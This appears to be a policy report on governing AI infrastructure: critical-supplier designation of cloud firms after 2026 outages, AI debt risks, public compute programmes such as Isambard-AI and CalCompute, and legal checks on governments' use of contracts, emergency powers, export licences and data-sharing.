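Financial supervisors start with the companies that rely on a technology supplier. A bank can check its own supplier, but it can't see how many other banks would fail to process payments if that supplier went down. The EU and Britain therefore let public authorities designate a technology company as critical to finance and supervise it directly. This is separate from designation under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which concerns competition.

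The EU's rules come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts, and the authorities started from these registers when choosing which providers to designate as critical (National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act sets the test for designation. The Treasury must consider how important the services are and the number and type of firms that use them. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) allows about six months for each decision, including time for the company to object.

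| | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | How a large failure would affect financial services, which firms rely on the provider and for what, and how hard it is to replace | Whether failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it |
| Who designates | Three EU financial authorities acting together | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' recommendation |
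| Designated so far | 19 companies in November 2025, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Bloomberg | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, from 13 July 2026 |
| Inspection and testing | Authorities can demand records, inspect premises and recommend changes | Regulators can demand information, investigate and set rules; companies must test their resilience and report major incidents |
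| Strongest measure | National authorities can make banks suspend or end their use of the provider | Regulators can bar the provider from serving financial firms |

The EU authorities can also impose a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months, on a provider that refuses to cooperate. For a company with an annual turnover of $365 billion, the penalty could reach $10 million a day, or about $1.8 billion in total. The penalty enforces access and reporting, so a provider does not owe it merely for rejecting a recommendation.

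Cutting a provider off is a much weaker threat than it looks, because a sudden ban would cause the disruption regulators are supposed to prevent. The Treasury found that two-thirds of British firms rely on the same four clouds, according to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle 'critical'* (2026). Regulators could credibly threaten to ban one of these providers from taking new customers, or to give its existing customers two years to leave. On the four tests of accountability, these regimes are strong on seeing what providers do and demanding reasons, and weaker on imposing consequences.

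The British regulators are still setting up parts of the system and are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)). They have also agreed to share information with their EU counterparts, so neither side should have to investigate the same servers alone.

### Two outages in four weeks

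On 20 October 2026, a power fault in one part of Google's London cloud disrupted banks, courts and websites. The app and cards of Revolut, a digital bank, were still partly down at 5 p.m. *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026) contrasts Revolut with its competitor Monzo, which keeps a completely separate backup bank for such outages.

Microsoft's November outage lasted longer and reached much further. It began on Thursday the 12th, and Microsoft announced a full recovery on Saturday the 14th. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traced the failure to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that connect users to Exchange Online, the company's email service. Maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams chat traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft could normally have handled all three together, but with the defect the servers stopped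 responding. Its systems then automatically redistributed the traffic, and the failure spread. The outage disrupted email, Teams, the Copilot assistant and several security products.

Financial firms had trouble even where their own trading systems worked. Traders in Tokyo could still buy and sell, but settlement staff had a growing backlog of confirmations, and some banks in Singapore could not complete financing deals (EconoTimes' *Microsoft Outage Delays Trade Checks and Settlement Work at Banks* (2026), based on Bloomberg's coverage). A Taiwanese firm confirmed trades by fax. An analyst at the rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million worldwide (Reuters' *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026)).

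Almost every hospital trust in Britain lost email during a Microsoft outage, and some cancelled operations, according to Breese (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure*. Courts also postponed cases. Up to 99 per cent of civil servants use Microsoft to communicate. A minister told Parliament that there were "no major critical service impacts" and that emergency departments stayed open, but admitted that a longer outage could have been more serious. The minister was probably right about emergency care, but patients whose operations were cancelled may consider those services critical too.

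Microsoft had been a designated company for four months. One outage is weak evidence that the regime has failed, because designation does not guarantee that nothing will break. But the outage does expose a limit in the law, which gives the regulators powers only over services to financial firms (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). They can ask Microsoft how banks lost their email, but they cannot do so for the hospitals and courts that lost the same service at the same time. A health regulator would need its own legislation to get similar powers.

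A second supplier helps only if the two fail independently. If each is down one day in 500, both would be down on the same day about once in 680 years. That estimate no longer holds if the backup relies on the first supplier for passwords, or if the staff who must switch it on can be reached only through an email system that fails in the same outage. An inspector should therefore ask a bank to run on its backup for a day, rather than accept a contract with a second cloud provider as proof that the backup works.

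### Whether the regimes could cover AI models

The British test is not limited to cloud providers. If enough banks used one company's model for essential work, the Treasury could designate that company, and the EU's definition of technology services seems broad enough to cover AI models too. Neely sees the same pattern forming around AI models, because a bank that uses one to make credit decisions has to answer to customers and regulators for something it cannot supervise.

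A model developer might still be harder to designate than a cloud provider. Banks can often replace one model with another, while moving all their records to a new cloud may take years. Many banks also buy models through Microsoft, Google or Amazon, which the authorities already supervise. The developer may then be only a subcontractor, although every bank that uses its model would be affected if it withdrew the model.

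A model can also fail without going offline, which is the larger difficulty. If forty banks used the same model to spot fraud and an update made it miss one type of stolen card, every server would run normally and the banks' resilience tests would pass, but thieves could exploit all forty at once. Supervisors would have to require notice of updates, let banks keep the old version for a while, and test both versions on the same past cases. They would also need staff who understand models, whereas cloud inspectors mostly need to understand networks.

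### The warning on AI borrowing

The same supervisors also watch for risks from debt. On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total and about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank put the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

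In an off-balance-sheet arrangement, a hyperscaler might set up a separate company that borrows $10 billion and builds a data centre. The hyperscaler would rent the building and promise to cover part of the loss if the building's value falls. The $10 billion would not appear among the hyperscaler's own debts, but the hyperscaler may have to pay some of it just when demand for AI is weak and its other income is falling.

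Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in a developer, the developer pays a cloud company, and the cloud company buys chips from the chip maker. Each can report growth, but if the developer's customers spend less than expected, all three companies and their lenders lose money.

The Bank said that the financial system had been resilient and that AI investment had supported growth, and it did not predict a crash. Technology shares on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion in one week in November and partly recovered, with little effect on other markets. This is reassuring about a short fall in share prices, but less so about a long one in which companies could not refinance their debts.

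### How dependence becomes leverage

A company gains leverage over the state when ministers fear the consequences of its failure more than the company does. After the bank rescues of 2008, governments learned that lenders charge such a company less interest because they expect taxpayers to save it. On $100 billion of debt, a rate half a percentage point lower saves the company $500 million a year, an advantage a smaller competitor would not get. The company can also warn that a fine, a forced sale or a limit on training would endanger pensions and jobs, and this warning can weaken oversight even if it is true.

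In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a US federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for chips, then withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. His argument is good if one developer fails through its own mistakes, but much weaker if several get into trouble together because they depend on the same investors and expectations about AI revenue.

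The Bank of England can limit how much British banks stand to lose on an American hyperscaler, even though it cannot control how much the hyperscaler borrows. A bank may generally lend no more than a quarter of its core capital to one group of connected borrowers, so a bank with £20 billion of such capital could lend a group up to £5 billion. If that bank lends £1 billion to each of ten data-centre companies that all rely on rent from the same hyperscaler, supervisors should treat the companies as one group, which would put the bank £5 billion over the limit.

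Governments that could keep a company's services running without its owners would also have less reason to rescue those owners. When the energy supplier Bulb collapsed in 2021, a court-appointed administrator ran it with public money until a competitor bought it, and customers kept their power. Britain has no such procedure for cloud companies, and one would be difficult to design because the designated companies are mostly European subsidiaries of American groups. An administrator in London might take over the contracts but still need engineers, software and servers that belong to the parent company abroad.

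## Building public compute and public models

Public compute is AI computing capacity that a public body owns or funds and allocates by public rules. It can make a government's threats against a cloud company more credible, because hospitals and tax offices could run their software elsewhere. It can also let researchers and auditors test models without depending on the companies they study. And it gives the state its own engineers, who can tell a regulator whether a request is technically impossible when a developer says it is.

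These purposes require different kinds of access to chips. An auditor needs a few at short notice, while a hospital needs some that are always available. Training a large model takes thousands of chips at once for weeks, and other users have to wait.

### Four programmes compared

| Programme | Capacity in late 2026 | Public money | Users | Who runs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | About 3.8 × 10^18 operations a second, on many owners' machines | $35 million over five years for coordination | About 900 research teams and educators | Two university supercomputer centres, for the National Science Foundation |
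| California's CalCompute | None | None in the law that created it | None | A 14-member consortium is to design it |
| UK AI Research Resource (AIRR) | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol, plus a new AMD machine in Cambridge | About £350 million by 2030, and £1 billion pledged for expansion | 414 university projects, plus companies | Two universities; officials allocate the time |
| EU gigafactories | None; at least 700,000 chips planned | Up to €10 billion of about €30 billion | None | Private consortia, which sell time to public bodies |

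NAIRR mostly connects computers that already exist. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, and is now making it permanent (GovExec, 2026). A $35 million grant pays for a new operations centre (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*), but it cannot pay for infrastructure (GrantExec, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*). Even if it could, $7 million a year would rent only about 400 chips at $2 an hour. NAIRR's capacity is less certain. The figure in Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, which is attributed there to NSF, equals about 3,800 H100s if it counts 16-bit operations.

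California has not yet built CalCompute, the public computing platform provided for in SB 53, the same law that requires frontier developers to report to the state. The Legislature asked for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform", ideally within the University of California, but the provision takes effect only once a budget funds it. A consortium's design for the platform is due on 1 January 2027. In the spring of 2026, the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, was still seeking the money the consortium needs before it can form.

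Britain's programme is further along. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports on an evaluation that the government commissioned from the consultancy London Economics. The evaluation described the speed of the set-up as "remarkable", and about two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Users have a reason to praise free computing, so the number of projects is firmer evidence than their opinions.

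The EU already supports 19 smaller "AI factories", a €2.6 billion investment according to EuroHPC JU, its supercomputing agency. The gigafactories would be much larger, with at least 100,000 chips each, and should open by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, found that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened in July. The agency has since extended the bidding to a final deadline of 4 February 2027, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

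### Own or rent

Renting as many chips as Britain has in Bristol would cost about $95 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. At $1.30 to the pound, the £350 million in the table, from the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, would cover that rent for nearly five years. That sum also covers the Cambridge site, so owning is probably a little cheaper as long as the machines stay busy, but renting is much cheaper if they are idle half the time.

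The stronger argument for owning compute is control. A government that owns its chips can let an auditor use them the same day, even in a shortage, when it would have to wait with other customers to rent them.

India chose to rent computing capacity through its IndiaAI Mission. Private companies supply the chips and the government pays part of the bill, so approved users pay about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour on average. By late 2025 the pool had about 38,000 chips, seven times as many as the Bristol machine. India got this capacity without building a data centre, and can switch to newer chips as suppliers buy them. However, the suppliers control the machines, and the government keeps none of them when a contract ends.

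Britain also pays for some users to rent compute. The UK government's *Cloud access call* offered small companies up to £400,000 each in credits with approved cloud providers. At $2 per chip-hour (one chip running for one hour), £400,000 buys about 260,000 chip-hours, 13 times the limit on small companies' quick-access route to the public machines. The credits are generous, but if the approved providers are hyperscalers, they also give public money to the firms whose position public compute is supposed to weaken.

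The gigafactories combine the two approaches. Private consortia will own and operate the sites, while EuroHPC and participating countries buy time on them. Public money could therefore cover as much as a third of the cost without giving the public a controlling share. KI Bundesverband (2026), an AI industry association, wants the EU to reject any consortium that a non-European hyperscaler dominates or controls. Without such a rule, a programme meant to reduce dependence on American cloud companies could fund the expansion of one of them.

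### Who gets time

A public computer needs a rule for turning people away. Britain's largest recent competition offered up to 8 million chip-hours on the Bristol machine, Isambard-AI, or about a sixth of what it can supply in a year. The UK government's *AI open access call* sets out how it works:

1. Each project asks for between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours.
2. Applicants review up to five proposals from other applicants. They belong to a different review pool from the proposals they mark, so a harsh mark cannot improve their own ranking.
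3. Officials sort the proposals into three tiers. The top tier has priority, with a partial lottery if there is not enough time for all of it.
4. The middle tier shares whatever remains, also partly by lottery.
5. Officials from the research funding agency and the business department make the final decision.

The lottery makes it harder to favour one good proposal over another. But officials choose the priority subjects, which include fusion energy, materials and medical research. A proposal to test a welfare ministry's AI system for errors would not fit easily among them. Applicants who have used AI chips before also have an advantage, which favours those who already had access.

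That auditor would do better with the Gateway route for first-time users, which gives up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months. To support oversight, a government could also reserve a share of public compute for auditors and let an independent body allocate it. Five per cent of Isambard-AI would be about 2.4 million chip-hours a year, enough for nearly 240 10,000-chip-hour projects.

Companies have to pay for part of their projects. When a small company develops a product, the free computing can cover at most 45 per cent of the project's eligible costs. If it receives computing worth £45,000, it has to spend at least £55,000 of its own money on the rest. This limits how far the state can subsidise one company against its competitors.

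In India, the government gave the start-up Sarvam AI 4,096 H100s for six months to train a model for Indian languages. That was about a fifth of the pool at the time. A country that wants a large domestic model has to concentrate its chips this way, but officials then choose which company gets to build it.

### Why open models and public compute need each other

Lovén (2026) argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that providing public compute without open models, or the reverse, only changes who controls access. A university that can download a model but has no chips to run it can study the model only if the owner of the chips allows it. If a public agency has chips but the best models are closed, the agency decides who may use those models, on terms it has agreed with the developers.

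The NAIRR pilot has a version of the second problem. Part of OpenAI's contribution was credits for AI safety research using its own models. These help researchers who could not otherwise afford the models, but a researcher who criticizes OpenAI would depend on the company's willingness to keep providing credits.

Lovén goes further and argues that half of the solution can be worse than none, because companies adapt to the half that exists while the old problems continue without the other half. The essay gives no example of this, and the claim seems too strong for small projects. Dozens of neoclouds rent out chips, so an auditor with an open model and a modest budget does not depend on any one owner. The argument is more convincing for a project that needs thousands of chips.

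Lovén proposes tying the two together, for example by making open weights a condition of using public compute. Britain scores proposals in its main competition on four criteria, and openness is not one of them. Public First's *Capability, control and growth* proposes giving open-source developers preferential access to AIRR, which would cost little because the machines already exist. A strict open-weights rule would have drawbacks, though, because a hospital that trained a model on patients' scans might have good reasons to keep the weights private, and some models may be too dangerous to publish.

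Switzerland has built both public compute and a public model. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained a language model called Apertus with the Swiss national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code, and the means to reconstruct the training data. A researcher who finds a false claim in the model's answers can look for its source in the training data, which is impossible with the weights alone.

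The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, for a total of about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold for the most closely regulated models and about a sixteenth of California's threshold. Apertus was already well behind the best commercial models when it came out.

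A public service that only wants a good model it can keep would probably choose a company's open-weight model over a weaker public one. But companies can stop publishing their weights, and if that happens, a state with people who have already trained a model can still train new ones.

### The board and the next machine

The law on CalCompute would create a 14-member consortium to design it, but doesn't specify who would run it. California's Secretary of Government Operations, who serves the governor, would appoint eight members: four from universities and laboratories and four technical experts. The speaker of the state assembly would choose three from trade unions, and a senate committee would choose three from groups such as consumer advocates. The secretary's appointees would have a majority, but the legislature's six could at least see the plans and object. The consortium dissolves once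 it delivers its report, so the state would still have to decide who allocates the computing time.

Chip suppliers can also influence public compute programmes. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists AMD, Intel and Nvidia among its partners. Their engineers can help researchers get more out of the machines, but a company should have no part in choosing the next machine if it hopes to sell it.

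The next machine matters because chips age quickly. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers in the year to November 2026, Salmon reports. In Cambridge, the Zenith supercomputer has already replaced Dawn, which had supported more than 350 projects, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. The government put £36 million into the upgrade to increase the site's computing power sixfold, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026).

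A £200 million supercomputer that lasts five years costs £40 million a year to replace, before electricity and staff. If a legislature pays only for the first one, ministers can later end the programme by not funding a replacement. Britain's Labour government and its predecessor argued at length over whether anyone had set aside the money for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. Funding over several years would make such disputes less likely, and would also protect researchers whose findings embarrass a minister. Old chips remain useful, since an auditor who runs a model a few thousand times rarely needs the latest ones.

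### What 5,448 chips are enough for

Isambard-AI's chips are roughly comparable to the H100. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public AI computer, has about 0.1 per cent of Google's capacity. Whether that is enough depends on the task. The estimates below assume that training runs at 40 per cent of peak speed. They also assume an open model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, which fits on 16 of Isambard-AI's chips with memory left over.

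| Task | Share of Isambard-AI | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit the open model | 16 chips, or 0.3 per cent | A month |
| Run 100 copies for public services during an outage | 1,600 chips, or 29 per cent | As long as the outage lasts |
| Train a model the size of Apertus | The whole machine | About five weeks |
| Train a model with 10^26 FLOP | The whole machine | About a year and a half |

The machine is therefore large enough for audits, most academic work and running open models, although many researchers would lose access to it during a long outage at a cloud company. It cannot train frontier models. Anthropic's chips could already have done the last task in days.

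Some auditors also need more than extra chips. To examine the inside of a closed model, they need its weights, which they can get only if the developer agrees to share them or a law requires it.

The planned expansions would change some of these answers. Twenty machines like Isambard-AI would have about 109,000 chips and could reach 10^26 FLOP in less than four weeks. If each gigafactory chip has the computing power of two and a half H100s, a single site could reach that total in about 12 days. But all seven sites together would have about 1.75 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Broadcom shipped in Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The gigafactories may let Europeans train a model in 2028 that would have been among the best in 2026.

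Britain's demand for public compute is hard to estimate. Salmon also describes a study in which the consultancy Technopolis put current British demand at 33 to 40 billion chip-hours a year, with national programmes meeting about 15 per cent of it. Those two figures are hard to reconcile, because 15 per cent would be at least 5 billion chip-hours and Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million. The 15 per cent probably reflects how survey respondents get their computing, and Technopolis warns that users of national facilities were likely to be overrepresented. London Economics provides better evidence of a shortage. It found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied, but that new allocations to start-ups were already beginning to strain it.

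### Objections to public compute

Companies already rent out computers, so governments need a good reason to spend public money on their own. A machine like Isambard-AI has a modest cost and gives auditors a computer that the companies they study cannot take away. The gigafactories are harder to defend because they cost far more and will still be small compared with the hyperscalers. Electricity in the EU can also cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). Power for a 200-megawatt site would cost about $88 million a year at $50 a megawatt-hour, and $263 million at three times that price. The EU could reduce the risk by building two or three sites first and waiting to see who uses them.

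Public compute also does little to reduce dependence on chip makers. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia's chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. A government that owns its chips can keep using them if a supplier refuses to sell it more, but it will fall behind within a few years.

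Britain has tried to widen its choice of AI chips by buying AMD chips for Cambridge and by ordering early from three British start-ups, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. The contracts are worth £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). An early order gives a start-up income before its product is ready for the market, but the chips may turn out to be worse than Nvidia's. The government's venture fund has also invested in Fractile and OLIX, which may make it awkward for the state to reject their chips.

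Finally, public compute could create a new concentration in the state's hands. Isambard-AI has 0.1 per cent of Google's capacity, which gives the British government no power over the AI market but could give it power over researchers who cannot afford to go elsewhere. Most of the computing that British academics use still comes from other sources, with national facilities providing just under a third, according to Technopolis. The government can pause anyone's access to Isambard-AI for high-priority projects or "urgent national requirements". It may need that power in an emergency, but it could also use it to stop an unwelcome study. Such misuse would be harder if the government published the reason for each pause and let researchers appeal to someone outside the ministry, or if the machines were divided among several universities that each allocated part of the time.

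## Limiting what the government itself does with suppliers, compute and data

A government can control far more compute than it owns. It can attach conditions to its contracts, make suppliers serve it first, buy shares in them and withhold the export licences they need. It can also pressure a company's directors and combine the records that separate departments hold on the same people. The US government did or reportedly considered each of these things in 2025 and 2026. Each has a different legal basis and a different body that could object.

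### Contract terms

A buyer as large as the US military can change an industry's rules without a new law, using only its ordinary power to decide what it buys and on what terms. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use", according to Lawfare. A developer whose terms of service forbid mass surveillance then has to drop the ban for this customer or lose the Pentagon's business. This choice led to a court dispute with Anthropic.

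Elected officials have a good claim to decide how the government uses a model, since the developer is unelected. But "lawful" uses include anything that Congress has not yet forbidden. US agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, though they would have needed one to demand such data from a phone company. A model could search this kind of data on millions of people in a day. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office that a competition was unfair, but not that the contract's terms are dangerous. If Congress learns of a particular use, it can refuse to fund it.

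### Emergency production powers

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can order a company to accept a government contract and put it ahead of other customers' orders. The president has to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). With AI chips in short supply, both findings would be easy to make. But the government could not use the Act to seize the chips, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense points out.

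It is less clear whether the Act could force a developer to supply a model, as the Pentagon threatened to do to Anthropic in February 2026 (*US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the answer depends on what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The government therefore has a better case for buying a model the developer already sells than for making the developer train one without safeguards. The two sides would probably argue over whether a ban on surveillance counts as a term of sale.

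Presidents of both parties have used the Defense Production Act for purposes far from war. Joe Biden invoked it during a baby formula shortage and based the reporting duties in his 2023 AI order on it. The Mercatus Center thought the latter use stretched the Act beyond its text and history. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes spending under Donald Trump, most recently on a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, concludes that the Act has become a general tool of presidential economic policy. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone.

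A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill that would limit priority orders to declared disasters, public health emergencies and national emergencies. Including national emergencies weakens the limit considerably, because the president declares them and dozens are usually in force at once. The bill would also loosen a spending control. Congress now has to pass a law before the government spends more than $50 million on purchases and subsidies to fix one industrial shortage. Under the bill, officials would only have to notify two committees, for spending above $100 million.

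### Shares and export licences

In August 2025 the US government bought about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Congress had set aside for grants under the 2022 CHIPS Act. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. These terms give it very little formal control, but two weeks before the deal President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The chief executive stayed in the job.

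Intel's other shareholders could object to the price, and Congress could object to the use of its grants. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reports that a Senate panel has since proposed limits on the Pentagon's shareholdings, an oversight board and briefings for legislators. A board would be most useful if it could see officials' private requests to a company as well as their votes as shareholders.

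Export licences give the government influence over companies in which it has no stake. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which chips a company may sell abroad. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for licences. The same Act forbids fees for licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But the companies had little reason to sue, because they wanted the sales, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review.

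The department can also act quickly for ordinary security reasons. On 16 November 2026 it issued an interim final rule to close a loophole in its controls on AI chips (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). This type of rule can take effect before an agency has considered public comments. That makes sense when smugglers might use the delay, but it leaves congressional committees as almost the only bodies in a position to object to a bad rule.

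### How Nvidia's chief executive returned

Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November 2026 over personal conduct. US officials suspected that a woman with whom Huang allegedly had a relationship was a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. Six days later the directors voted unanimously to do so.

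In between, Trump had called for Huang's return several times and reportedly joined a board meeting by phone to argue for it, according to Mollman in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*. The board said it was confident that Huang posed no security risk because it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government". It named no officials and gave no evidence. Senators from both parties asked who had given the assurance and on what basis.

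No law gives the president a say in who runs Nvidia. The Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed threatening Nvidia's board with the Defense Production Act. The Act does not cover personnel decisions, but an official told the paper that the government could use it to shift Nvidia's production to less profitable military work (The Jerusalem Post, *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*). The Pentagon said these discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

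Nvidia's board might have changed its mind without Trump. Shareholders and thousands of employees wanted Huang back, according to The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia*, and the shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the day of the announcement. But the directors also knew that the government decides on Nvidia's export licences and was investigating its business practices, so a request from the president put pressure on them even without a threat.

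The security assurance is more troubling than the lobbying. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that administration officials spent a weekend planning Huang's return and offered the company assurances. Only a few senior officials reportedly knew of the talks. The officials who wanted Huang back were therefore also vouching that his return was safe. Counterintelligence staff with no part in the lobbying should have assessed that in writing and sent a copy to the congressional intelligence committees. Congress could also require officials to report any contact with a company's directors about who should lead it.

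### Joining separate government databases

A tax office holds records of where people work, a health ministry of their illnesses and the border police of their travel. Each department collected its records for one purpose, and keeping them separate limits what any one official can learn. Joining the records used to take months because names and formats differed, but AI models can now match them and summarise the result for each person.

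The US Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing between agencies, and a 1988 amendment sets conditions for many computerized comparisons of records. The agencies must write an agreement stating the purpose and legal authority, get approval from a data integrity board in each agency, and send it to Congress. The agreement expires after 18 months unless they renew it for up to a year. These are good rules, but the boards consist of the agencies' own officials, and the rules exempt some law enforcement and security work.

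In March 2025 Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data, to reduce waste and fraud. An office that cannot check death records, for example, may keep paying pensions to the dead. But agencies soon used shared data for other purposes. The immigration service asked the tax authority for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. Many of these people had filed tax returns on the understanding that the authority would keep their details confidential.

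### Procedures that restrain officials

Most of these powers have legitimate uses, so a legislature usually has to regulate how officials use them. It can start by turning internal policies into law. A Pentagon directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite a directive alone. In 2026 a Senate panel approved statutory rules on military AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026)), and the Center for American Progress urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the annual defence bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). The bill had not become law as of 8 December 2026 (House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)).

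Domestic surveillance and the use of force need separate approval, because officials should not be free to choose whom to watch or attack with a model just because they have permission to buy it. In Britain, a minister signs a warrant to intercept communications, but it takes effect only after an independent judicial commissioner approves it. For force, the law could require a named commander to approve each target and record the evidence and the time spent reviewing it. An inspector could then use these records to identify approvals made without proper checks, such as 80 targets in an hour.

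Logs are probably the most effective of these safeguards when an outsider reads them. A US surveillance court found, from reviews of the FBI's search records, that staff had improperly searched a foreign intelligence database more than 278,000 times. One search covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI then required staff to give written reasons for these searches and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches. Its searches for Americans fell from almost 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, although one cyber investigation had inflated the 2021 figure. An AI system should similarly record who asked what, which databases it searched and which version of the model answered. The department using it should not be able to delete those records.

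Some misuse leaves no entry in the official log, so investigators depend on staff to report it. In August 2025 Charles Borges, the chief data officer of the US Social Security Administration, complained that staff from Trump's cost-cutting team had copied records on more than 300 million people to a cloud server without the usual oversight. The agency said the data were secure. Borges resigned within days, saying the agency had made his job impossible, so a law that only forbids dismissal would not have helped him. Whistleblowers also need protection from losing their duties or security clearance, and a way to take secret evidence to a legislative committee without asking their department's permission.

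Expiry dates force a legislature to reconsider a power, but only briefly if renewal becomes routine. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times. The latest renewal, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026 by changing a single date. The renewal was part of a stopgap budget that passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Few members could have opposed the renewal without also voting to close much of the government.

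An expiry date limits agencies somewhat. When the Defense Production Act lapsed in late 2025, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, though they could arguably still place orders under existing ones (Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). A better expiry clause would require a separate vote and a published audit of how officials had used the power.

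### What the Dutch parliament found

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that a legislature can discover a lot about what a government has done, but may discover it late. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score benefit claims for the risk of fraud or error, and counted a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Staff checked the high-scoring claims by hand. When they found a small mistake, they often demanded a whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Many families lost their homes or savings.

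In 2017 one of the authority's lawyers warned in a memo that it was acting unlawfully and should compensate parents. Her superiors ignored the memo, and parliament did not see it for three years. In late 2020 a parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath. It concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice". It blamed the officials, but also parliament for writing such a harsh law and the courts for upholding it.

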